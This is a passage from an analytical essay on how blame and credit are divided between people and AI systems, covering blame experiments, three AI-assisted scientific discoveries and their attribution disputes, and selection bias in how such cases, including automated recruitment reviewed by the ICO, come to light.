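| AI chooses goal and method | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants cared about control, since they blamed the user much less when the AI chose the method. But the user's blame barely changed when the AI also chose the goal. In that version, the user had asked for neither the money nor the theft, yet still received a blame score of almost 50. This looks like a mild form of the moral crumple zone, although participants blamed the AI more.

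The ratings also show that blame is a poor measure of influence. Participants estimated how likely the theft would have been without the user, and how likely it would have been without the AI. When the user had ordered the hacking, the two estimates did not differ significantly, but participants blamed the user 39 points more than the AI. In a further experiment that swapped the roles of the human and the AI, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when both did the same thing.

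When the story included the AI's developer, participants saw the user as less of a cause, but they did not see the AI as less of one. An official who approves a bad decision may therefore look less responsible once people hear who built and bought the system. Carro and Lagnado's stories involve an obvious crime, and none of the conditions in the table includes a person who reviews the AI's work. To test the moral crumple zone directly, researchers would vary how much time and information a reviewer had and ask participants who was to blame for an error she approved.

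### Three discoveries and the people behind them

Uber had a legal reason to emphasise what its employees did. In scientific research, an AI company may gain more by showing how little people did. Researchers, however, may want credit for themselves, so it is notable when they play down their own part.

In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Whether such an algorithm existed had been an open problem for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the three researchers described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2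 Astra, and their own work as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result.

This statement is fairly credible because it reduces the credit they can claim. It also separates tasks that a single author list would not distinguish. The three researchers apparently had little influence on the central idea, but they had a say in whether and how it was published. If they would have held back a faulty proof, they weren't rubber-stamping it. How much they added depends on what the model could have done without them, and nobody has reported a comparison in which the model had to check and explain the proof alone.

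In December 2026, Google DeepMind said that a team of AI agents using an internal version of Gemini 4 had proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about number theory objects called class groups. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents, and a computer checked the main theorems.

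"Guided" could mean that Pagano chose the problem and let the agents work on it alone, or that he repeatedly told them which approach to abandon. The computer check establishes that the theorems are correct, so the result doesn't depend on Pagano having found every error. But the check doesn't show where the ideas came from. DeepMind could find out by rerunning the agents without one of his suggestions, and a record of who contributed what would help it choose which suggestions to test.

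Anthropic's enzyme discovery led to a dispute over how much people had guided the AI. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

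Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If this is accurate, it answers the suspicion that the idea leaked from Copenhagen, but it doesn't show how much people guided the agents. A few sentences from a biologist could have determined most of the result if they told the agents which family of enzymes to examine, even though the agents' 21 hours add up to almost 20,000 hours of work. The full instructions, including those from any earlier failed searches, would be much better evidence of human influence than the number of agents. The two teams may also have found the same system independently, since they could have searched similar data for similar patterns.

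### How cases become known

These cases became known because something went wrong or the result was remarkable, so they can show that a practice exists but not how common it is. Suppose 1,000 public offices use AI with a human reviewer, and in 100 of them the reviewer rubber-stamps the AI's output. If 20% of those offices end up in court, compared with 1% of the others, judges will see 20 offices with rubber-stamping and 9 without. Rubber-stamping would then appear in 69% of the court cases but only 10% of the offices.

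Selection distorts the research cases too. A proof that comes almost entirely from an AI is more likely to be reported than a mathematician's routine use of a chatbot. Failed projects are even less likely to be reported, so nobody can tell from the successes whether guidance like Pagano's usually helps.

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* gives a somewhat better picture of ordinary practice. The ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. It also found that employers with meaningful human involvement need to apply it to every candidate at a given stage. If software rejects 800 of 1,000 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the other 200, she had no part in the 800 rejections.

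The employers volunteered to talk to the ICO, which did not audit them. Those with the most to hide may not have volunteered, so solely automated decisions could be even more common among employers in general. A regulator could get a better estimate by inspecting a random sample of decisions at randomly chosen employers.
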